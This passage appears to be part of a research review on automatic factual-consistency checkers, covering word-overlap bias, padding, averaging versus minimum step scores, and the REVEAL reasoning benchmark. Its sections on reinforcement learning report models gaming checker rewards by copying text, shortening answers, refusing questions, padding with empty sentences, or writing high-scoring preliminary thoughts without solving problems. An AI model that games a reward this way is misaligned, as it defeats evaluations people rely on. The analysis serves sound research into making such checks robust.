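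All five checkers showed the pattern that word matching would produce. They caught fewer of the unsupported claims as overlap with the source increased, and in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of those in the high-overlap bins. They also rejected supported claims more often when those claims shared few word pairs with the source. A summarizer that rephrases facts can therefore score worse than one that copies them, even if both are accurate.

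The same contrast appears between the benchmark's two news collections. CNN/DailyMail summaries copy much of their wording from the article, while XSum summaries reword heavily. The table shows each checker's error rates on both.

| Checker | CNN/DailyMail: unsupported claims accepted | CNN/DailyMail: supported claims rejected | XSum: unsupported claims accepted | XSum: supported claims rejected |
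|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 71.2% | 2.2% | 21.4% | 27.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 69.5% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 28.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 59.3% | 10.0% | 36.6% | 26.6% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 66.1% | 14.8% | 26.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59.3% | 11.0% | 25.8% | 32.2% |

Every checker is far more lenient on CNN/DailyMail. Besides differing in word overlap, the CNN/DailyMail claims are whole summaries, in which a checker can more easily miss one wrong detail. The set also has only about 60 unsupported claims.

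Wrong labels may exaggerate the pattern. Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate, but Seo and colleagues later judged that more than half of the "unsupported" CNN/DailyMail claims in their sample were supported or ambiguous. If mistaken "unsupported" labels are common among nearly copied claims, some of the checkers' apparent errors on those claims were correct answers. Wrong labels are less likely to explain the rejected paraphrases, which were labeled "supported", because most of the doubtful labels were "unsupported".

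Checkers that test entailment imperfectly, and never count shared words, might also produce part of this pattern. An unsupported claim with high overlap often differs from its source in one small detail, which is hard to notice by any method, and a paraphrase takes more understanding to check than a copy. The bins therefore show where the verdicts are unreliable, but not exactly how the models reach them.

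### Claims whose evidence lies in different chunks

Godbole and Jia looked for the claims most at risk when a checker reads a document in chunks. For each claim, they subtracted the highest ROUGE-2 precision for any single chunk from the precision for the whole document. If a claim has ten word pairs, of which eight occur somewhere in the document but at most five in any one chunk, the difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

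Claims with a difference above zero were the ones that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B often relabeled from supported to unsupported when it processed text in chunks. Changes in the opposite direction were always below 5%.

The loss was greatest on WiCE, the collection of Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite. On documents of more than 500 words, the checker accepted 84.4% of supported claims when given the whole document and 63.3% when given chunks. With chunks, it rejected slightly more unsupported claims (90.6% instead of 86.5%), but its balanced accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.9%.

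This experiment is weaker evidence of word matching than the bins are. If half of the support for a claim is in another chunk, the chunk the checker is given does not entail it, so even a perfect checker would reject the claim.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Checkers don't all make much the same mistakes, as they would if shared words fully determined their verdicts. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B often flag different claims, although their average balanced accuracies are almost identical (76.9% and 76.7%). Godbole and Jia found that the two agreed even less on datasets with few unsupported claims, as is usual with a good summarizer. Someone who studies a summarizer's errors by reading the flagged claims could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

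MiniCheck-RoBERTa and GPT-3.5-turbo also score within about a point of each other on average, but MiniCheck-RoBERTa is stricter. It accepted 24% of unsupported claims and rejected 29% of supported ones, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 35% and rejected 21%.

Such differences matter more when people use a checker to estimate a system's error rate. They grow when people score whole responses instead of single claims, because a response counts as supported only if every claim in it is. The table shows the results for one interview summarizer, the one for which GPT-4-turbo's estimates were furthest off.

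| Judge | Sentences judged unsupported | Summaries with at least one such sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have nearly the same balanced accuracy on these interviews, about 69%, but one underestimates the share of faulty summaries by 29.8 percentage points and the other overestimates it by the same amount. At the sentence level, their errors are 12.9 and 12.2 points.

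Arithmetic explains most of the growth. If 19.2% of sentences are unsupported and errors are independent, a three-sentence summary has a 47% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence (1 − 0.808³). If a checker flags only 6.3% of sentences, it will flag about 18% of three-sentence summaries.

The effect should be stronger for reasoning, where a chain may have many more than three steps. Suppose 2% of steps are invalid and a checker flags 6%. Again assuming independence, 18% of ten-step chains would contain an invalid step, but the checker would flag at least one step in 46% of all ten-step chains.

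Adjusting a checker's cut-off can make its estimated rates more accurate. Using six systems' answers to questions, Godbole and Jia adjusted Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's cut-off until its estimated rate for one system matched the human labels, then applied that cut-off to the other five. The average error in the estimated rates fell from 14.4 to 3.4 points. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy instead raised the average error to 20.2 points.

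However, no single cut-off can fix the problem with shared words. A stricter cut-off would catch more of the errors in nearly copied sentences but would also reject more of the accurate paraphrases, and a more lenient one would do the reverse.

### Claims that surface features misjudge

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, used a broader set of surface features than word pairs. They trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from features such as word overlap, without any model of what the texts mean. They then applied it to new summaries and claims, and divided these by how well it did:

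- Easy: the network was right, with a confidence in the top 80% of its scores.
- Medium: it was right with less confidence, or wrong with a confidence in the bottom 20%.
- Hard: it was wrong with more confidence than that.

An unsupported claim that copies long phrases from its source would probably be hard, and so would an accurate but thorough paraphrase.

The test covered six checkers, including SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini prompted for a consistency score. All six had their best ROC-AUC on the easy cases and did markedly worse on the hard ones. SummaC-Conv and the question-based QuestEval already dropped sharply on the medium cases, while the newer checkers dropped less. MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini were among the most robust on the hard cases, although their scores fell there too.

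Any checker that gives surface features some weight, even a sensible amount, will lose accuracy in the hard group, because the group contains only cases in which those features strongly indicate the wrong answer. A checker that used those features alone would rank every unsupported claim in the group above every supported one. The difference between checkers is therefore more informative than the drop itself, and it suggests that newer checkers depend less on surface features than SummaC-Conv does.

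Mislabelled claims also tend to end up in the hard group. Suppose 7 of 100 claims have the wrong label, and a surface classifier correctly guesses the true status of 80% of claims. It will appear wrong on about 6 of the 7 mislabelled claims and about 19 of the other 93. Mislabelled claims then make up almost a quarter of its apparent mistakes, but only 7% of all claims. So some of the checkers' apparent failures on hard cases are probably correct verdicts.

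Sorting existing claims by overlap can't fully separate these explanations, because claims with high and low overlap also differ in other ways. Ramprasad and Wallace also ran more direct experiments, in which they edited summaries without changing their meaning.

### Is copying a fair cue?

It is arguably reasonable for a checker to give higher scores to sentences that share more words with the source, since copied sentences are usually supported.

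The human judgments in *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) support this. Durmus, He and Diab left exact copies of source sentences, or of parts of them, out of the annotation because they considered such copies very likely to be faithful. These copies made up about 70% of the output of one summarizer trained on CNN/DailyMail. In its other sentences, 13% of the three-word sequences were new, and 70% of the annotators' judgments were "faithful". When the same type of summarizer was trained on XSum, 97% of the sequences were new and only 40% of the judgments were "faithful".

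Comparisons between datasets leave open whether rewording itself causes errors. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this by making the same summarizer copy more or less. While the summarizer generates text, their method multiplies the probability of a candidate summary by a penalty for each copied fragment:

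penalty = 2^(−L²/h²)

Here L is the number of words in the fragment and h sets the strength of the penalty. With h = 4, a copied fragment of four words halves the summary's probability, and one of eight words divides it by 16. Inverting the formula rewards copying. The table shows the results for BART on CNN/DailyMail, with 600 human judgments per row. The rewording score runs from 0% for a complete copy to 100% for entirely new wording.

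| Setting | Rewording | Judged factually consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% |
| No adjustment | 17.6% | 91.2% |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% |

Every row uses the same summarizer and articles, so this is good evidence that forcing a summarizer to reword leads to more errors. A checker could do better than chance using only the amount of copying in a summary.

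But the same study also found that models can have very different error rates at the same level of copying. Dreyer and colleagues used the trend for each model to estimate how often its summaries would be consistent at a rewording score of 50%. The estimate was 84.4% for BART trained on CNN/DailyMail and 56.7% for BART trained on XSum.

Durmus, He and Diab found something similar for individual sentences. After they removed the copies, ROUGE-2 correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at only 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail and not significantly on XSum. A method that generates questions from the summary and answers them from the article reached 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum.

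Even if word overlap is a fair cue on average, the binned results from Godbole and Jia show a problem. Claims in the same bin have similar overlap, so the checker can't use overlap much to separate supported claims from unsupported ones. It has to use something else, and it misses about half of the errors in nearly copied claims from summaries and long answers.

How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. Suppose 10 of 100 nearly copied claims are unsupported, and a checker rejects half of these and accepts 95% of the supported ones. It accepts about 90 claims, of which 5 are unsupported. Someone reading summaries can still be fairly confident in an accepted claim, mainly because most nearly copied claims are supported in the first place.

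### Shared words between a step and its premises

In reasoning, an invalid step can easily reuse the words of its premises, and a valid one can avoid them. Take the premise "Every nurse who signed the form received a key" and combine it with different second premises:

| Second premise | Step | Valid? | Word pairs shared with the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is a nurse who received a key. | Dana signed the form. | No | 2 of 3 |
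| Dana is a nurse who signed the form. | Dana signed the form. | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Dana is a nurse who signed the form. | At least one key went to Dana. | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The step in the first row is invalid because the rule does not say that only nurses who signed received a key, so Dana could have got hers in some other way. The step shares the word pairs "signed the" and "the form" with the premises, and only "Dana signed" is new. The same step in the second row has the same overlap but is valid. The last step is also valid, although it shares no word pairs with its premises. Any overlap cut-off low enough to accept it would also accept the invalid step.

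Word overlap is probably less useful for judging whether a reasoning step is valid than for judging whether a summary sentence is supported. Copying from the source is a safe way to write a summary sentence, but a reasoning step has to say something new to be useful.

Many errors in summaries, especially XSum summaries, bring in outside material, which tends to lower word overlap with the source. In a self-contained problem, by contrast, valid and invalid steps mostly use the same few names, objects and numbers. They often differ in a small word such as "every", "only" or "if", or in word order. The models in the HANS experiments missed these differences.

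A checker's acceptances also become less trustworthy if more of the high-overlap steps are invalid. If 50 of 100 such steps were invalid, instead of 10, the checker that rejects half of the nearly copied errors and accepts 95% of the supported claims would accept about 72 steps. About a third of those, 25 steps, would be wrong.

This argument isn't based on measurements, and it could be wrong for some kinds of reasoning. Language models often repeat given facts before using them, and those repetitions are valid and share many words with the problem. Steps that assume something that isn't in the problem will often share few words with it, so word overlap would help to catch them.

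Godbole and Jia's method could settle the matter. Researchers would sort human-labelled steps into bins by their ROUGE-2 precision against their premises, then compare the share of valid steps across bins. They would need to leave out steps that only repeat a premise, as Durmus, He and Diab left out copied sentences, because many such repetitions could make overlap look like a good guide to validity.

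## Tests with edited and padded summaries

Sorting existing claims by how much they overlap with their source can't fully explain why checkers misjudge them, because claims that copy the source differ from other claims in more than wording. Editing a summary gives a cleaner test because the experimenter can change only one thing. The score should rise if the edit removes an error and stay about the same if it changes only the wording.

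### Corrections and harmless rewordings

Ramprasad and Wallace ran this test on the six checkers they had compared on easy and hard cases. They used summaries from GenAudit, a collection in which people had marked factual errors and fixed them with as few changes as possible. A GPT-4 model also rewrote the summaries in ways meant to keep their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or replacing words with synonyms.

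SummaC-Conv did not score the corrected summaries higher, but its scores changed when only the wording did. QuestEval's scores barely changed after corrections either. AlignScore and UniEval, a language model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality, responded to corrections but were too sensitive to harmless rewording. MiniCheck and UniEval struggled particularly with negation. For example, one summary said that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day. Scores often fell after rewrites such as one saying that the author "did not realize" the test was on a different day.

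GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score consistency, did best. It consistently gave the corrected summaries higher scores, and its scores changed little with the rewordings. The rewritten summaries may contain some new errors, since Ramprasad and Wallace checked only a sample of them.

### The same rewordings on long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* repeated the rewording test in November 2025 with science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. People wrote all the original summaries, and GPT-4o made seven altered versions of each. The table gives average scores on the court judgments for five of the six checkers. "MiniCheck" in the table is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

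| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

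MiniCheck and UniEval scores were fairly stable under edits other than negation. Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38, below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The large drops for negation are weaker evidence than they look. A separate NLI model labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other type of edit. The study attributes this to negations that spread over several sentences and keep the overall meaning. But one of its printed examples changes a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations to say that they do not. Many of the low scores were therefore probably correct.

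The study has no human labels for the original summaries, so its results show how stable the scores are, not how accurate. Their accuracy is doubtful because SummaC-ZS gave the human-written summaries of science fiction stories an average score of only 0.13.

### Padding and the average

Ramprasad and Wallace also added short pieces of text with no factual content to summaries. This raised the scores given by SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. The gain was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. A developer comparing summarizers by their average score could therefore mistake the effect of such text for an improvement in the summaries.

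Averaging explains part of this. The three sentences in SummaC's example matrix scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. If the summarizer adds a sentence copied from the article and that sentence scores 0.98, the average rises to (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04 + 0.98)/4 = 0.75, even though the unsupported sentence is still there and the minimum is still 0.04.

In general, adding a sentence with score p to a summary of n sentences with average m changes the average to:

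new average = (n × m + p)/(n + 1)

Padding therefore helps short summaries most. Adding one copied sentence to a one-sentence summary that scores 0.04 raises its average to 0.51, just enough to pass a cut-off of 0.5.

One edit in the long-document study inserts an unrelated sentence from the source, which allows a rough check of this formula. The court summaries average 4.2 sentences. If the new sentence scores 0.98, SummaC-ZS's average should rise from 0.38 to about 0.50, and it rose to 0.48. The science fiction summaries average 12.5 sentences, so the effect should be smaller. The formula predicts a rise from 0.13 to 0.19, which matches the result. For the computer science summaries, the average rose from 0.18 to 0.23, somewhat more than the predicted 0.20.

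Some of Ramprasad and Wallace's individual examples are also consistent with averaging. MiniCheck gave one claim a score of 0.005, the padding alone 0.98, and the two together 0.49, which is the average. But SummaC-Conv gave another claim 0.26, its padding alone 0.99, and the two together 0.85. The average would be about 0.63, so something besides averaging must have contributed.

### Why a chain needs the minimum

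Averaging sentence scores can make sense for a summary, because a reader can still use the correct sentences when one is wrong. In a chain of reasoning where each step depends on the ones before it, one invalid step leaves the conclusion unsupported, so the chain should get the score of its weakest step. Adding steps then can't raise the score, so padding can't hide an error.

Scoring a chain by its lowest-scoring step is less reliable when the scores are noisy, because errors add up over the steps of a chain as they do over the single facts of a claim. If its mistakes are independent, a checker that accepts 95% of sound steps will accept only 36% of sound twenty-step chains (0.95²⁰), and it would have to accept 99.5% of sound steps to accept 90% of those chains. Long chains will also tend to score lower than short ones of the same quality, so comparing minimums favours short solutions.

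Checking rejected steps a second time would let more sound chains pass. If a second checker also accepts 95% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only 0.25% of sound steps fail both checks and 95% of sound twenty-step chains pass. But if each checker accepts 20% of invalid steps, the second check raises the share of invalid steps that pass from 20% to 36%. In practice, the two checkers will probably share some mistakes, which reduces the benefit of the second.

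Another option is a softened minimum, such as the one that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used for solutions to mathematical problems. It is a weighted average in which lower scores count for more:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / sum over all steps j of exp(−rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the score of step i. The result approaches the true minimum as T approaches zero. For scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, the softened minimum is 0.04 with T = 0.1 but 0.45 with T = 1. Adding another step with a score of 0.98 raises the T = 1 result to 0.55, so too much softening brings back the padding problem.

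Cheng and colleagues trained a model on human labels to score the correctness of each step, then used the softened minimum of those scores to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the chosen solution was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer. This supports using step scores with extra weight on the worst step, though the test didn't compare the minimum with an average.

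### Language-model checkers and their own knowledge

Padding hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's scores, but the model tended to judge claims partly by information from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this by pairing facts from Wikipedia with the real articles, and false versions of those facts with articles altered to support them. A checker should give the higher score to whichever claim the article supports, even if that claim is false.

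GPT-4o-mini gave the unsupported claim a higher score than the supported one in 0.2% of cases with real articles and 3.1% with altered articles. The gap between the scores of supported and unsupported claims also narrowed with altered articles, so the error rate with a fixed cut-off would probably be higher than these percentages.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects when language models graded answers to questions. They replaced the reference answer with a wrong one, for example changing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. They told the grader to follow the reference, so it should have accepted "Lehmann" and rejected "Buffon". GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 percentage points across four collections of questions, with both random and plausible replacements. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched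 what a grader itself believed. This is good evidence that the graders' own knowledge caused the errors.

Newer models and models that reason before answering did better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The open-weight Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49 points without reasoning and up to 14 with it. Prompting a model to reason step by step was less reliable. On science questions, it reduced GPT-4o's loss from 22 to 18 points for plausible replacements but increased it from 49 to 66 for random ones.

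*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when grading. It suggests that the problem may be worse in stronger models, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest the opposite and are more direct evidence, since they come from grading. However, they tested short factual answers, and results for summaries might differ.

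This weakness matters in reasoning whenever a premise is false or merely assumed. "Penguins can fly" follows from "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds", but a checker that relies on its own knowledge may reject this valid step. Proofs by contradiction would be especially difficult to check because they derive consequences from a false assumption. Such a checker may also accept a true statement that the premises do not support.

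### Training a summarizer against an entailment score

A summarizer trained to raise a checker's score may find weaknesses that no experimenter thought to test. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a summarizer in this way on XSum. The summarizer wrote a summary, an NLI model estimated the probability that the article entailed it, and training made summaries with high probabilities more likely. The full reward was:

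reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × (closeness to the original summarizer)

The second term is a constraint that discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The table compares the original summarizer, which has 11 billion parameters, with versions trained under a strong constraint (α = 0.2) and a weak one (α = 0.1). The two trained versions also differ in how randomly they chose words. For the human judgments, three people assessed each of 100 summaries.

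| Measure | Original | Strong constraint | Weak constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the NLI model accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Human judgments of "supported" | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Human ratings confirmed the improvement. With the weak constraint, the share of supported summaries rose by about 29 points as rated by people and 31 as measured by the NLI model. Copying increased only slightly, and people also rated the summaries as better at covering the main points.

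After training, the NLI model accepted nearly all the summaries as supported, while people accepted little more than half. Of 39 summaries that most raters judged unsupported, 28 had added a detail such as a name, number or job title, and the NLI model had accepted most of these. One gave a man's job as ambassador, which the article did not mention. The NLI model may have relied on prior knowledge instead of the article, a mistake much like GPT-4o-mini's. Training can't remove errors that the checker fails to detect, so a high score after training is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same score before training.

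Part of the gain came from leaving out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summarizer had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had made one vaguer, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". A much smaller summarizer, with 220 million parameters, left out so much that its summaries were half as long as the reference ones.

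### Copying and refusing to earn the reward

Copying became a serious problem when Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B judged to be supported. Copied sentences almost always pass this test, so the expected reward rises with copying:

reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

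Here s_a is the share of self-written sentences that are supported, s_c is the share of copied sentences that are supported, and ρ is the share of all sentences that are copied. In one human-labeled collection, 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones were unsupported. At those rates, an answer with no copied sentences would score 0.878 on average and a fully copied one 0.981, even though the model's own writing had not improved.

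The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. A word counts as copied if it belongs to a matching run of at least five words. The last column shows how often answers contain the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
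| With a constraint on drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model learned to give very short and mostly copied answers. The constraint on drift, similar to the one Roit and colleagues used, kept copying at its original level but led to more refusals. The penalty for copying made the model refuse most questions and write many more empty sentences, which the checker accepts because they contain almost no claims.

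Pham and colleagues got better results by giving credit only to sentences that were not copied and that the passages supported but the question alone did not. They also compared each sentence with all the other sentences the model had produced for that question, so that a bad sentence could not benefit from being in a good answer. Over four models and five sets of questions, this reduced the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38%, and answers contained 46% more supported self-written sentences. In a blind human check of one model, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

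Using several checkers may also make a reward harder to exploit. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) combine several checkers' scores to decide which of two similar summaries is better, and discard pairs on which the checkers strongly disagree. This should reduce the influence of any one checker's faults, but not of faults the checkers share.

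### Training a reasoner against a step checker

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, applied a similar reward to reasoning. They trained small models to answer questions about a passage and used a factual-consistency checker to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the passage. When the final answer was correct, each supported sentence earned +1 and each unsupported one −1. Correct but uninformative sentences can also earn this reward, so the method penalizes sentences that add little information.

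For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers faithful to the passage rose from 66.2% to 79.8%. The method also restarts the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence, so the step rewards may not account for the whole gain. The rewards test only whether the passage supports each sentence, not whether it follows from the earlier ones.

Cheng and colleagues trained models directly on scores for the correctness of mathematical steps and compared two ways of combining those scores. With the usual method, which adds up the scores of later steps, training collapsed almost immediately. The model learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem. Taking the minimum of those scores instead was much more stable and reached results comparable to training on correct final answers, in about a third as many training steps. Adding a check of the final answer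 on 10% of the problems further reduced exploitation of the scores and produced the best model.

Using the minimum step score removes the reward for padding, but it doesn't require a chain to make progress. A chain that repeats "Anna has 3 boxes" five times has a minimum close to 1. A reasoner trained against a step checker would therefore probably learn to restate its premises, make trivial inferences or stop early, unless the reward also required progress. Based on the three tests that Pham and colleagues used, the reward could credit only steps that are both supported and new. Their test for copying only compares words, though, so "There are three boxes, and they belong to Anna" might still count as new. Where the answer to a problem is known, the reward can include a check of the final answer, which a chain can't pass by just restating the premises.

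## REVEAL: an entailment model applied to reasoning steps

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether a model that checks summary sentences well also checks reasoning steps well. They used REVEAL, a collection of model-written answers in which people labelled every step. An 11-billion-parameter NLI model judged whether a Wikipedia paragraph supports a step and whether a step follows from the steps before it. It beat every other system at the first task but came last at the second, which suggests that checking a reasoning step differs from checking a summary sentence.

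### Attribution steps and logical steps

REVEAL's 704 questions come from four collections. Some ask for a fact that takes two look-ups to find, some ask whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and some ask for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models wrote 1,002 answers, with 3,360 steps in total, where each sentence counts as a step.

An attribution step introduces a fact that needs an outside source. A logical step draws an inference from the question or from earlier steps. In the answer about Texas and California, the two population figures are attribution steps, and "Thus, Texas has a bigger population than California" is a logical step. Annotators who judge the logic assume all the stated facts are true. A few steps do both and get a label for each.

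For every attribution step, a search program retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs. The annotators read them one at a time and stopped when a paragraph fully supported or contradicted the step. They also judged whether the inference in each logical step was correct, but skipped any logical steps that came after an invalid one. Five annotators from a pool of 13 labelled nearly every answer and wrote a reason for each label.

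### Macro-F1

Jacovi and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages one score for each label. The score for a label is:

F1 = 2 × steps correctly given the label / (steps given the label + steps that should have it)

Suppose 80 of 100 steps are valid, and a checker accepts 60 of these and rejects 15 of the 20 invalid ones. It labels 65 steps valid, so its F1 for "valid" is 2 × 60/(65 + 80) = 82.8%. It labels 35 steps invalid, so its F1 for "invalid" is 2 × 15/(35 + 20) = 54.5%. Its macro-F1 is the average of the two, 68.7%.

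The same checker has a balanced accuracy of 75% because it judges three quarters of each group correctly. Its macro-F1 is lower because that measure also reflects how many of its rejections are mistaken, which is 20 out of 35. Guessing can score below 50% on macro-F1. When 80 of 100 steps are valid, accepting every step scores 44.4%, and tossing a coin scores about 45%.

### The same model on both tasks

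The NLI model comes from the team behind *TRUE* and was trained on SNLI, MNLI, VitaminC, and collections of claims about Wikipedia and science exam statements. The other systems were general-purpose language models with eight worked examples in the prompt, plus FacTool, a fact-checking program based on GPT-3. The table shows macro-F1. Attribution had two labels, fully supported and not fully supported.

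| System | Attribution | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model (11 billion parameters) | 88.4% | 47.3% |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9% | 77.6% |
| Flan-PaLM (540 billion) | 85.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3 | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| FacTool | 71.1% | – |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 65.2% | 59.4% |

On attribution, the NLI model beat a model almost 50 times its size. The task is close to what the NLI model was trained for, because it involves checking a single claim against a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 words. Judging by its scores for the two labels, the NLI model was right about nine times in ten on both supported and unsupported steps.

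The NLI model did little better than chance at judging logic. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) concludes from these results that ready-made NLI models may be unsuitable for judging whether a step is valid, although both *ROSCOE* and *ReCEval* use them for this. The paper also finds that a system's attribution score barely predicts its logic score, but this depends heavily on including the NLI model. The correlation is about 0.1 across the five systems with both scores in the table. It rises to about 0.7 without the NLI model, though the four remaining systems are too few to establish much.

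### Opposite mistakes

The two F1 scores also reveal what kind of mistakes each system made. Out of every 100 steps, let a be the number of valid steps it accepts and b the number of invalid steps it rejects. Then:

F1 for "valid" = 2a/(100 + a − b)

F1 for "invalid" = 2b/(100 + b − a)

The NLI model scores 57.6% and 37.1%, so a ≈ 34 and b ≈ 15. The next table converts these numbers into shares, assuming, as the paper reports, that 80% of the steps are valid. Its last three columns are estimates.

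| System | F1, valid | F1, invalid | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 57.6% | 37.1% | 43% | 75% | 59% |
| Flan-UL2 | 85.1% | 33.8% | 87% | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-3 | 86.7% | 32.2% | 91% | 26% | 59% |
| Flan-PaLM | 90.2% | 47.1% | 95% | 37% | 66% |
| PaLM-2-L | 90.3% | 64.9% | 88% | 70% | 79% |

The NLI model rejected more than half of the valid steps, while GPT-3, Flan-UL2 and Flan-PaLM accepted most of the invalid ones. PaLM-2-L rejected about 23 steps in every 100, slightly more than the number of invalid ones, so it hardly fits Jacovi and colleagues' description of all the prompted models as biased towards accepting.

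The NLI model ties with GPT-3 and Flan-UL2 on balanced accuracy but comes last on macro-F1, because it makes most of its mistakes on valid steps, which are far more common than invalid ones. Its last place therefore partly reflects the choice of measure. But a balanced accuracy of 59% is still poor, and PaLM-2-L did much better on the same steps.

The paper is inconsistent about how many logical steps are valid. The text gives 87.5%, the counts (1,063 of 1,250) give 85%, and the results give 80%. The 87.5% figure can't apply to the steps in this test, because it would make only 12.5% of them invalid, and the NLI model correctly rejected about 15% of them. If 85% were valid, the model would have caught nearly all the invalid steps but rejected more than half of the valid ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

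### Why the NLI model rejected so many valid steps

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not prepare a model for complex logical structures. The way they set up the task may also have contributed.

The annotators seem to have used a looser standard than entailment. Their questionnaire asked whether the inference in a step was "consistent with the previous steps". One of the paper's sample answers says that Taco Bell has thousands of locations and that Roy Rogers, another restaurant chain, has fewer than 500. It concludes that more people will go in and out of Taco Bell each year. The paper counts this answer as correct, and most people would agree, but the conclusion is very likely rather than certain. A model trained to reserve "entailment" for what must be true should reject it.

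The NLI model may also not have been given the question. The paper defines a valid step as one that follows from the question and the earlier steps, but its printed prompt for this task has a slot only for the earlier steps. If the NLI model's input also left out the question, the model could not have connected "So the answer is no" to the question it answers.

Neither explanation accounts for the results on invalid steps. If the model had simply applied a stricter standard, it should have rejected nearly all of them, but with valid steps making up 80% of the total, it accepted about a quarter of the invalid ones. A lower cut-off would have accepted more valid steps, but the published scores don't show how many more invalid ones it would also have accepted.

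### One verdict for the chain or one for each step

Jacovi and colleagues also had the prompted models judge whole answers. In one version, a model received the question, the answer and all the evidence, and gave a single verdict. In the other, it judged each step separately, and the answer failed if any step did. About 80% of the answers were incorrect, mostly because the retrieved paragraphs did not support some step. The table shows macro-F1.

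| Model | Single verdict | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-3 | 35.6% | 71.9% |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4% | 58.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5% | 54.4% |

All four models scored higher when checking step by step than when giving a single verdict. With a single verdict, three of them scored below 44.4%, the score for calling every answer incorrect.

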